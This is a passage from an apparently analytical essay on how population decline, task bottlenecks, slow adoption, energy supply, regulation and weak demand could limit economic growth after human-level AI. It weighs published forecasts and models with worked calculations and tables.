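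This calculation assumes that more AI can always compensate for fewer people. But some steps might always need a person, perhaps because the law requires human approval or because a trial needs human patients. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive but can't help any further. Technology at first grows by 10% a year instead of 1%, and after ten years it is 58% better than today. By then its growth has slowed to 2.4% a year, and if the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, technology can never exceed 3.9 times its present level. Jones's ceiling would therefore still exist, but a forecast of very high growth in the decade after AGI could be correct.

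Population decline has its largest effect if AI arrives late. In the example without AI, after 75 years there are 31% fewer researchers, technology is growing by about 0.2% a year, and GWP is 7% below its peak. Some forecasting questions exclude rebounds by requiring output to exceed 130% of its previous peak. If AI then caused a boom, output would have to grow by 40% in one year to pass that test. Population decline hardly affects forecasters who expect AGI around 2030. But the AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is after the population peak in all the projections above. Anyone who accepts that date should expect a smaller and more slowly growing economy beforehand.

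Some models of automation leave out population decline. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) keeps the population fixed and acknowledges that this "obscures an important determinant of future growth". This simplification is harmless over ten years of rapid automation but much less so over a century of slow progress.

Replacing people with AI doesn't raise growth in every model that includes birth rates. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises long-run growth if it complements human workers and makes them sufficiently more productive. If AI is a close substitute for workers, it lowers their wages, and its benefits may not outweigh the effects of crowding out consumption and spreading capital more thinly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, by contrast, growth explodes when AI replaces workers. The disagreement is about what investors and households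 do with the income from AI, so better population data wouldn't settle it.

### Does ageing speed up automation?

Employers who can't find workers have a reason to buy machines. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found in earlier work that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more industrial robots. If this happens on a large enough scale, the added machines partly make up for the lost workers.

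In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) used data from 1950 to 2020 to compare countries' birth rates with GDP per working-age adult 20 years later (NBER, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*). Output per worker rose more where birth rates had been lower. They also studied local labour markets in the United States (MIT Stone Center, *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth*, 2026).

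Places with lower birth rates had more patents for labour-saving technology and faster growth in total factor productivity. Better education, women's entry into the workforce and more capital per remaining worker don't explain the pattern. To find out whether the number of people or their age mattered, the researchers compared countries' military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. The effect came from the loss of young people in particular.

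The gain was "large enough to fully offset the negative effect of population decline", according to the paper, as quoted in The Star's *Economies thrive with ‘smaller, older population’* (2026). If that continued, it would be a mistake to subtract a percentage point from a GDP forecast for every 1% fall in population, because output per person would rise to compensate.

That is good evidence about Japan or Germany, but weaker evidence about the world. A country with few young people can buy robots designed elsewhere and use ideas from places where the population is still growing. Such places were always available between 1950 and 2020, when the world's population roughly tripled. When the world's population shrinks, the supply of new ideas that Jones worries about could shrink too. The two findings are compatible, since one compares countries at a given time and the other concerns the total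 number of people having ideas.

AI could also weaken the effect. Firms automate in response to ageing because it makes workers scarce and expensive. If AI can do most jobs cheaply, firms will use it whether the workforce is young or old. The MIT Stone Center cautions that responses in the age of AI may differ from those of past decades. A forecaster who adds a boost from AI to a separate boost from ageing may be counting some of the same machines twice.

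### Fewer people at work

The number of workers can fall even while the population grows. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents what share of American adults would have a job or be looking for one. The share was 62% in February 2026, and the median forecasts for 2050 were:

| Group | Unconditional | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% |
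| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Under rapid progress, the economists forecast that participation will fall by 7 percentage points. To estimate how much of this is due to AI, Karger and colleagues compared it with the slow scenario, in which participation still falls by 2.8 points, to 59.2%. They attribute that smaller fall to ageing and other trends, and the remaining 4.2 points, or 60% of the total, to AI. Among about 270 million adults, 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

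The 60% could easily be too low, because some respondents may have expected AI to put people out of work in the 2030s and 2040s even in the slow scenario. The Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's forecasting agency, expects participation of 62.1% in the late 2040s. If that is the level to expect without much AI, then AI accounts for nearly all of the economists' 7 points.

The effect on growth depends on why participation falls. If it falls from 62% to 59.2% by 2050 because people retire, the labour supply shrinks by about 0.2% a year, which lowers annual growth by about 0.2 percentage points. If it falls further because machines have taken over people's jobs, output doesn't fall with it. Consistent with this, the economists expect fewer workers and faster growth under rapid AI progress than in their unconditional forecasts. Their pooled distribution gives roughly a one-in-seven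 chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the workforce by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Such a fall could accompany a boom, although some economists thought a mass exit from work might reduce GDP.

In their written explanations, economists gave an ageing population and falling immigration as reasons why AI might raise growth only modestly. Both are sound reasons for a low unconditional forecast, but their effects are small. American women have about 1.57 children on average, so the projected US population growth of 0.3% a year has to come from immigration and longer lives. If immigration fell enough to stop population growth, GDP growth would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. That is noticeable in a forecast of 2.5%, but it can't explain why the median economist expects 3.5% growth if AI surpasses people at most tasks, while others expect 30%.

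### Population after AGI

AI could change the population as well as the economy. The median forecast on Metaculus is that 8.79 billion people will be alive five years after AGI. That is close to ordinary projections for the 2030s, so most forecasters apparently expect little change that soon.

About 60 million people die each year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. If AI ended death altogether, annual population growth would therefore rise by less than one percentage point. A baby boom could raise it more, but the children wouldn't start work until after most forecast periods had ended. Longer lives might affect economic growth sooner through saving, because people who expect a long retirement save more. Wabenga Yango's *Artificial Intelligence, Aging, and the Macroeconomy* models increased longevity as a rise in the supply of savings.

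These changes could accumulate over a century. A Metaculus project that began in 2022 asked forecasters, including nearly 20 with excellent track records, about the world in 2122. They expected a population of about 8 or 9 billion, with some chance of as many as 20 billion. Some thought that by then medicine would extend lives faster than people aged, and that most pregnancies would take place in artificial wombs. Artificial wombs would make it easier to have children but not to raise them, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick blame low fertility on the way modern life makes a third child expensive. Even so, they accept that their projections "could change with AI".

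Digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, could multiply much faster than biological people. Income per person would then depend largely on whether statisticians counted them. If GWP grew by 30% in a year while digital people increased the total population by 50%, income per person would fall by 13% (1.30 / 1.50 = 0.87), but income per biological human would rise by about 30%.

Metaculus has asked for world GDP per person five years after AGI under both definitions. In copies of the questions from February 2025, the forecasts were:

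| Who counts as a person | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of more than $100,000 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans only | $20,320 | $28,340 | $52,680 | 4.1% | 15 |
| Biological and digital humans | $21,200 | $31,400 | $61,980 | 6.2% | 14 |

These answers can't both be right. Both are the same GDP divided by a number of people, and adding digital people can only make that number larger, so the second row should be equal to the first or lower, but it is higher throughout. Taken literally, the medians imply a negative number of digital people, about minus 10% of the biological population. Most likely, slightly different people answered the two questions and nobody compared the results. With only 14 or 15 forecasters, one or two optimists could easily produce such a gap. This is a reason not to read much into either figure or into growth rates derived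 from them.

### Forecasts that mix survival with catastrophe

Only a catastrophe could change the human population very quickly, and it can raise GDP per person even as total output falls. Suppose a pandemic kills 15% of the population but leaves factories, computers and AI systems intact, so that output falls by only 2%. Output per person then rises by 15% (0.98 / 0.85 = 1.15). If forecasters were asked only whether GDP per person would grow by 15% in a year, this would count as a boom. The more work machines do, the less output depends on people being alive, so this problem would get worse as AI improved. Questions about total GDP avoid it.

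Averages of very different futures are also hard to interpret. Suppose forecasters give an 85% chance that the population will be 8.9 billion after AGI and a 15% chance that a disaster will leave 4 billion people. The average, 8.2 billion, matches neither future and looks like a forecast of low birth rates.

A chance of disaster lowers the mean but may leave the median unchanged. In this example the median is 8.9 billion with or without the risk. If a forecast includes a 10% chance of extinction, its median is the 44th percentile of the futures in which people survive, because (50 − 10) / 90 = 44%. Metaculus's forecast of 8 or 9 billion people in 2122 is below the UN's 10.2 billion for 2100. Its forecasters may expect lower fertility than the UN does, but Metaculus also notes that they often take existential risks into account, which traditional projections tend to leave out. We can't tell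 from the total how much each contributed.

Combining separate forecasts adds a further error if income and population move together. Here is an example with two possible futures:

| | Probability | Population | GDP per person | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 80% | 9 billion | $30,000 | $270 trillion |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 3 billion | $60,000 | $180 trillion |
| Average | – | 7.8 billion | $36,000 | $252 trillion |

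Multiplying average population by average income gives $281 trillion, which is 11% more than the true average of $252 trillion, because the future with high income has few people. Forecasters could avoid these problems by answering separately for futures with and without a catastrophe and giving a probability for each. Metaculus partly does this in its questions on the five years after AGI, most of which exclude extinction. The questions still include other disasters, including some that most people wouldn't survive.

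### Which forecasts to adjust

Population decline makes a forecast too high if the forecaster simply extended the growth of the past century. With a constant population, world growth of 3% a year would require income per person to grow by 3% a year instead of 1.7%. Unless AI raises growth, such a forecast could be more than a percentage point too high by the 2080s, when the UN expects the population to stop growing. Forecasting income per person and multiplying it by an outdated population projection leads to a similar but smaller error.

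Population decline is not a reason to subtract anything from the economists' 2.5% or 3.5%. Those are forecasts of total growth by people who mentioned ageing and immigration themselves, so a further deduction would count the same decline twice. A deduction is also wrong, or at least too large, if scarce workers lead firms to automate as they did between 1950 and 2020.

A forecast of growth after AI has replaced most workers could be too low if the forecaster reduced it to account for demography, because the number of people no longer limits production in that economy. But correcting the mistake would change little. Even if economists had taken a full percentage point off their 3.5% forecast for ageing, adding it back would give only 4.5%. For forecasts of 30%, a population decline of 1% a year is well within the margin of error. Whether such growth is possible depends far more on the other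 inputs machines would need.

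## Other limits on growth: bottlenecks, slow adoption, physical inputs and demand

A shrinking population barely affects a forecast of 30% growth, but other constraints could lower it to 5%. Some would only delay a boom, while others would limit how much AI could ever add to output.

### Tasks that depend on each other

A hospital with free, instant diagnoses can't treat many more patients unless it also gets more nurses and beds. Economists call tasks that depend on each other in this way complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of some tasks is enough for unlimited output, but if σ is below 1, output stays limited as long as any essential task is scarce.

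Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over half of all tasks. Output compared with today is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a and b are the amounts of work in AI's half and the human half, both starting at 1. If AI's half becomes free and unlimited, 0.5/a shrinks to nothing and Y equals 2b. If the replaced workers stay idle, b is still 1 and output doubles. If they all move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, b is 2 and output quadruples. Over 15 years, that is growth of 4.7% or 9.7% a year. Both are upper limits on what AI adds, because no real task becomes completely free.

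If AI makes a share s of tasks free, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) when the replaced workers stay idle, and (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) when they move:

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 25 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

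An economy that grows by 30% a year for 15 years becomes 51 times as large. Even if every replaced worker moved to the remaining tasks, AI would have to make 86% of tasks free to achieve that growth if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, and 94% if it were 0.3.

The lower value comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), who call the scarce tasks "weak links". They rely partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. A review of many such studies puts that elasticity at about 0.3, and some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.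 If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computers got cheaper.

With σ at 0.3, doing all of today's software work for free would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing all cognitive labour for free, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. That calculation assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If those workers instead doubled the workforce on the remaining tasks, with no extra capital, GDP would rise by about 48% under the same formula, or 2.7% a year over 15 years.

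### The share of automated tasks keeps rising

These calculations assume that the set of tasks machines can do is fixed, but it has never stayed the same for long. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses' productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. They therefore built a second model in which automation funds research and research leads to more automation.

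The results depend on how quickly machines improve compared with people. If machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The fast case may overstate near-term growth, since growth is already 4.2% when the simulation begins in 2020.

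The historical figures are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in various years, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people across American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits would be largest. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment while the human workforce grew by 1% a year. These are good reasons to think weak links will disappear faster than they used to, but the objection comes without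 a rival model, so we can't tell how much faster.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) likewise forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it assumes automation will happen earlier than Jones (2026) does in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones argues that the large gains will come late because growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed "the vast majority of the weak links". In both, growth becomes very fast once AI has removed those links, but they differ on when that will happen.

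### A ceiling on output still allows a boom

Bottlenecks limit how much AI adds to output in total, but not how quickly. A fourfold rise in output is growth of 9.7% a year if it takes 15 years and 32% a year if it takes five. A reviewer of Davidson's study, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, imagines an economy with two products, where productivity doubles every year for one and never improves for the other. Growth eventually falls towards zero. But if the products start with equal shares of spending and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, the economy grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 3% in the fifth. Growth in the first year would be enough to resolve Metaculus' question about 30% growth as "yes".

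This may also explain a surprising result from GATE, the simulation by Erdil and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. On the formula above, making 30% of tasks free could at most double output. Output that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, so the formula's limit is compatible with the GATE result if automation happens fast enough.

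### From a capable AI to a useful one

How quickly the gains arrive depends on firms' use of AI. Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he expects firms to find AI worth using for few tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with a 2024 estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula but expected AI to add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times as much as Acemoglu did.

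Moderately more optimistic readings of the evidence on three inputs would be enough to produce a tenfold gap. The inputs are the share of tasks AI can do, the share of those tasks where it is cheap enough to be worth using, and the average saving. If each is 2.15 times as large, the result is about ten times as large (2.15³ ≈ 10).

Neither estimate is much use as a forecast of growth after human-level AI, because both describe tools like those of 2023, which helped people with some of their work. Putting better AI into the formula doesn't solve this, because the formula is an approximation meant for small changes. If AI did every task in the economy at no cost, the share and the saving would both be 100%, and the formula would give a doubling of productivity. Over ten years that is 7.2% a year, the most the formula can give.

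The measured effects so far are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Americans import most of the equipment, and imports don't add to American GDP. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, GDP was about 0.6% higher.

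The 0.3% figure is too low for a world forecast because it excludes imported chips, which count towards other countries' GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the extra spending, including those chips, comes to roughly 0.3% of world output, before subtracting any investment it displaced. More importantly, Furman's figure measures spending on AI rather than what AI produces. He thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves this effect out of the calculation.

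A commentary published by the IMF (2026) compares this with the early years of computers, when investment also appeared in the statistics before the benefits did. Computers spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. The benefits of electricity took even longer to arrive. Power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but factories gained most from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around small electric motors.

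Companies seem to be at a similar stage with AI. According to the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, most are still experimenting with it or running pilots, and about a third have begun to use it on a larger scale.

Slow adoption spreads the same gain over more years:

| Total gain in output | Growth if it takes 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 14.9% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Fourfold | 32.0% | 9.7% | 3.5% |
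| 25-fold | 90.4% | 23.9% | 8.4% |

With a 40-year lag like electricity's, even a 25-fold gain would produce growth of less than 10% a year. Human-level AI probably wouldn't take that long, because a firm could use it much as it uses a remote employee, without first rebuilding its factory. AI could also do some of the reorganising. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with "dropping a million new workers into the economy", but it seems to fit AI that can do whole jobs better than it fits today's tools. For the lag to last 40 years, new firms designed around AI would also have to take decades to displace the old ones.

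A technology can keep growth higher even after everyone has adopted it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb, whose effect on growth faded once everyone had one, with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. The table describes AI's whole effect if AI is like the light bulb, but growth could stay higher after adoption is complete if AI is like the microscope.

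### Robots, power and factories

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI with what people want, and slow automation. They found none decisive. The physical economy deserves the most attention, because the usual definitions of AGI don't require robots.

Cognitive jobs make up 62% of American employment. If AI did all of that work for free and no new robots arrived, output could rise at most 4.0-fold under the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.3, or 6.9-fold with σ at 0.5. Over 15 years, that is growth of 9.6% or 13.8% a year, assuming that all displaced cognitive workers, such as lawyers and programmers, become competent at the remaining jobs, such as building and nursing. AGI without new robots could therefore cause extraordinarily fast growth, but not 30% a year for 15 years.

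AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the robots would follow quickly. Its author, the physicist Damon Binder, thinks the machinery is fairly easy to build once AI can control it. He used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Steelworks buy power and machines, for example, and power stations buy steel. From the tables, he estimates that if no industry needed human labour, the whole set of industries could produce a second copy of itself in about a year, even without any new technology.

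Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that this calculation shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The calculation also describes an economy that has already shifted towards making machines. Today's economy mostly serves consumers and would first have to build far more steelworks and machine-tool factories. If the first doubling took four years, growth would be fast enough to transform the world but below the 30% threshold.

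History mildly supports the optimists. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. This shows that people can build factories, ports and power stations at that pace without AI, although it isn't a precedent for the richest countries.

Energy supply might be harder to expand. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so growth of 30% with no gain in efficiency would require more than 1,000 extra gigawatts in the first year. Epoch AI's *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* reports that GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the world's gas turbines, plans to produce 24 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028. That may be plenty for data centres, and gas turbines are only one source of power, but an entire economy growing by 30% a year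 would need far more new supply.

If energy makes up 5% of costs, its supply can't grow and everything else becomes unlimited, output could still rise up to 3.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, or 20-fold with σ at 0.5. If the energy supply quadrupled over 15 years, these limits would also quadruple, to about 14 and 80, which would allow growth of 19% or 34% a year over that period. So even a fairly scarce input needn't prevent very fast growth, provided its supply grows and the economy can use it more sparingly. Land and some minerals are tighter constraints because nobody can make more of them.

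Building all this also takes resources from other projects, at least at first. Furman finds that American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. Data centres aren't necessarily the cause, but an economy at full employment can't expand everything at once, and robots would relax that constraint only once they were built.

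### Regulation and waiting for results

Governments could slow growth by refusing permission to build power stations, or by requiring a person to approve every medical decision. Tasks that the law reserves for people limit growth in the same way as tasks that machines can't do. If such tasks were essential and made up 5% of the economy, they would limit output to the amounts in the last row of the bottleneck table.

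A country with strict rules falls behind rivals that don't have them. If a small economy grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would go from a tenth of the rest's size to equal size in ten years, and few governments would ignore that. But the pressure to loosen rules takes time to build, so the response might affect only the last few years of a 15-year forecast for the world. If the AI is dangerous, regulation could also be worth the lost growth, and competition between countries would be a reason for worry as well as for faster growth.

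Faster thinking can't shorten some delays in research, such as the time cells take to grow or patients take to recover. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for results, AI that thinks instantly makes it at most twice as fast. If waiting takes up 80% of the time, the project becomes at most 25% faster. If each round of a trial follows patients for five years, 15 years allows only three consecutive rounds.

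AI could avoid some of this waiting by running many experiments in parallel, simulating others and choosing better ones. The delays matter less for software than for medicine, and little for a boom that comes from building more machines of existing designs, as in Binder's calculation.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In September 2026, Moll and Imas set out five assumptions that they believe must all hold before AI can produce double-digit growth. They accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with the right parameters, but they think the real world is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions within 10–15 years.

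The first is fast automation across the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is a partial counterexample, since American growth reaches 15% in 2030 with AI doing only 30% of tasks, but that is growth in a single year. Keeping growth above 10% for 15 years would multiply output by at least 4.2. Under the bottleneck formula, AI would then have to take over at least about half of all tasks, even if all the replaced workers found new jobs.

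The second assumption, that people keep spending heavily on what AI produces, may fail because spending tends to shift towards whatever remains expensive. Aghion and colleagues note that agriculture's share of GDP often fell because its productivity rose quickly. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", such as care from another person. Because GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending, this shift would slow growth. If half of all spending goes to human services that grow by 1% a year, everything else has to grow by 19% for the total to grow by 10%. If human services take 90% of spending, the required growth rises to 91%.

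This is probably the strongest of the five. It doesn't depend on the technology failing, and it gets stronger as AI's products get cheaper. However, it applies mainly to consumption. If the owners of machines spend most of their income on more machines, as they do in the models that reach 30%, a large share of spending stays in the automated part of the economy.

The third assumption is that people buy the output and firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass production must decline if automation takes away the wages of the people who buy the products. According to the essay, none of the growth forecasts in Cunningham's collection is negative.

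The consultancy Oxford Economics has estimated this effect for mild automation. In its *AI Macroeconomic Impact Modelling*, successful adoption raises world growth in the 2030s from 2.4% a year to almost 3%. If displaced workers struggle to find new jobs and spend less, growth is 2.8%, so weak demand removes about a third of the gain.

A complete collapse in demand is harder to explain, because the income from everything that machines produce has to go to somebody. If it goes to owners instead of workers, the owners can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. Demand falls short if they want to save more than firms want to invest. Central banks would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but this stops working well once rates approach zero. Fast growth should make that less likely by raising rates, although one of Maresca's models has the opposite result. A slump caused by AI is possible,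 but governments could prevent much of it by giving people money to spend.

The fourth assumption is that AI doesn't enable cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value. Weak links make such attacks more damaging. With σ at 0.3, losing half of an essential service that accounts for 5% of spending, such as the payment system, would reduce output by nearly 8%. Jones also warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can be very costly. But attacks would have to leave output permanently 24% lower to reduce average growth over 15 years from 12% to 10%. Repeated attacks might do more harm by making firms afraid to connect AI to anything important.

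The fifth is that AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively. Double-digit growth doesn't seem to need this. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula can give 30% growth with constant technology, and AI research adds almost nothing to growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But explosive growth in technology could make up for failures elsewhere, for instance by leading to robots that can do the messy jobs.

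The five assumptions are less demanding than they would be if they were independent and all necessary. A short boom doesn't require the last one, and the first two overlap, because a task that nobody can automate also takes a growing share of spending. Moll and Imas's case rests mostly on the first two, where it is persuasive about average growth over 15 years but weaker against a single very fast year.

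### Delays and ceilings in a 15-year window

Adoption lags, experiments and the construction of power stations delay growth. Tasks that always need a person, and resources that nobody can make more of, put a ceiling on output. Regulation and weak demand could do either, depending on how long they last. A 15-year forecast can't easily distinguish a delay from a ceiling:

| | Output after 15 years (start = 1) | Average growth over 15 years | A year of 30% growth? | Output after 30 years |
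|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth for ten years, then 30% | 5.0 | 11.3% | Yes | 255 |
| 3% growth for 15 years, then 30% | 1.6 | 3.0% | No | 80 |
| Fourfold rise in five years, then 3% | 5.4 | 11.9% | Yes | 8.4 |
| Fourfold rise spread evenly over 15 years, then 3% | 4.0 | 9.7% | No | 6.2 |

The first and third economies look almost the same after 15 years, but after 30 years one is 30 times as large as the other. Five more years of delay would change the first economy's answer from "yes" to "no". A ceiling changes the answer only if the economy approaches it slowly.

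The same constraint should therefore affect some forecasts much more than others. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a ten-year delay hardly matters to Davidson's question about explosive growth by 2100, but it takes up two-thirds of Metaculus' window and all of a forecast for the five years after AGI. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, the first 75 years look the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people always have to do some.
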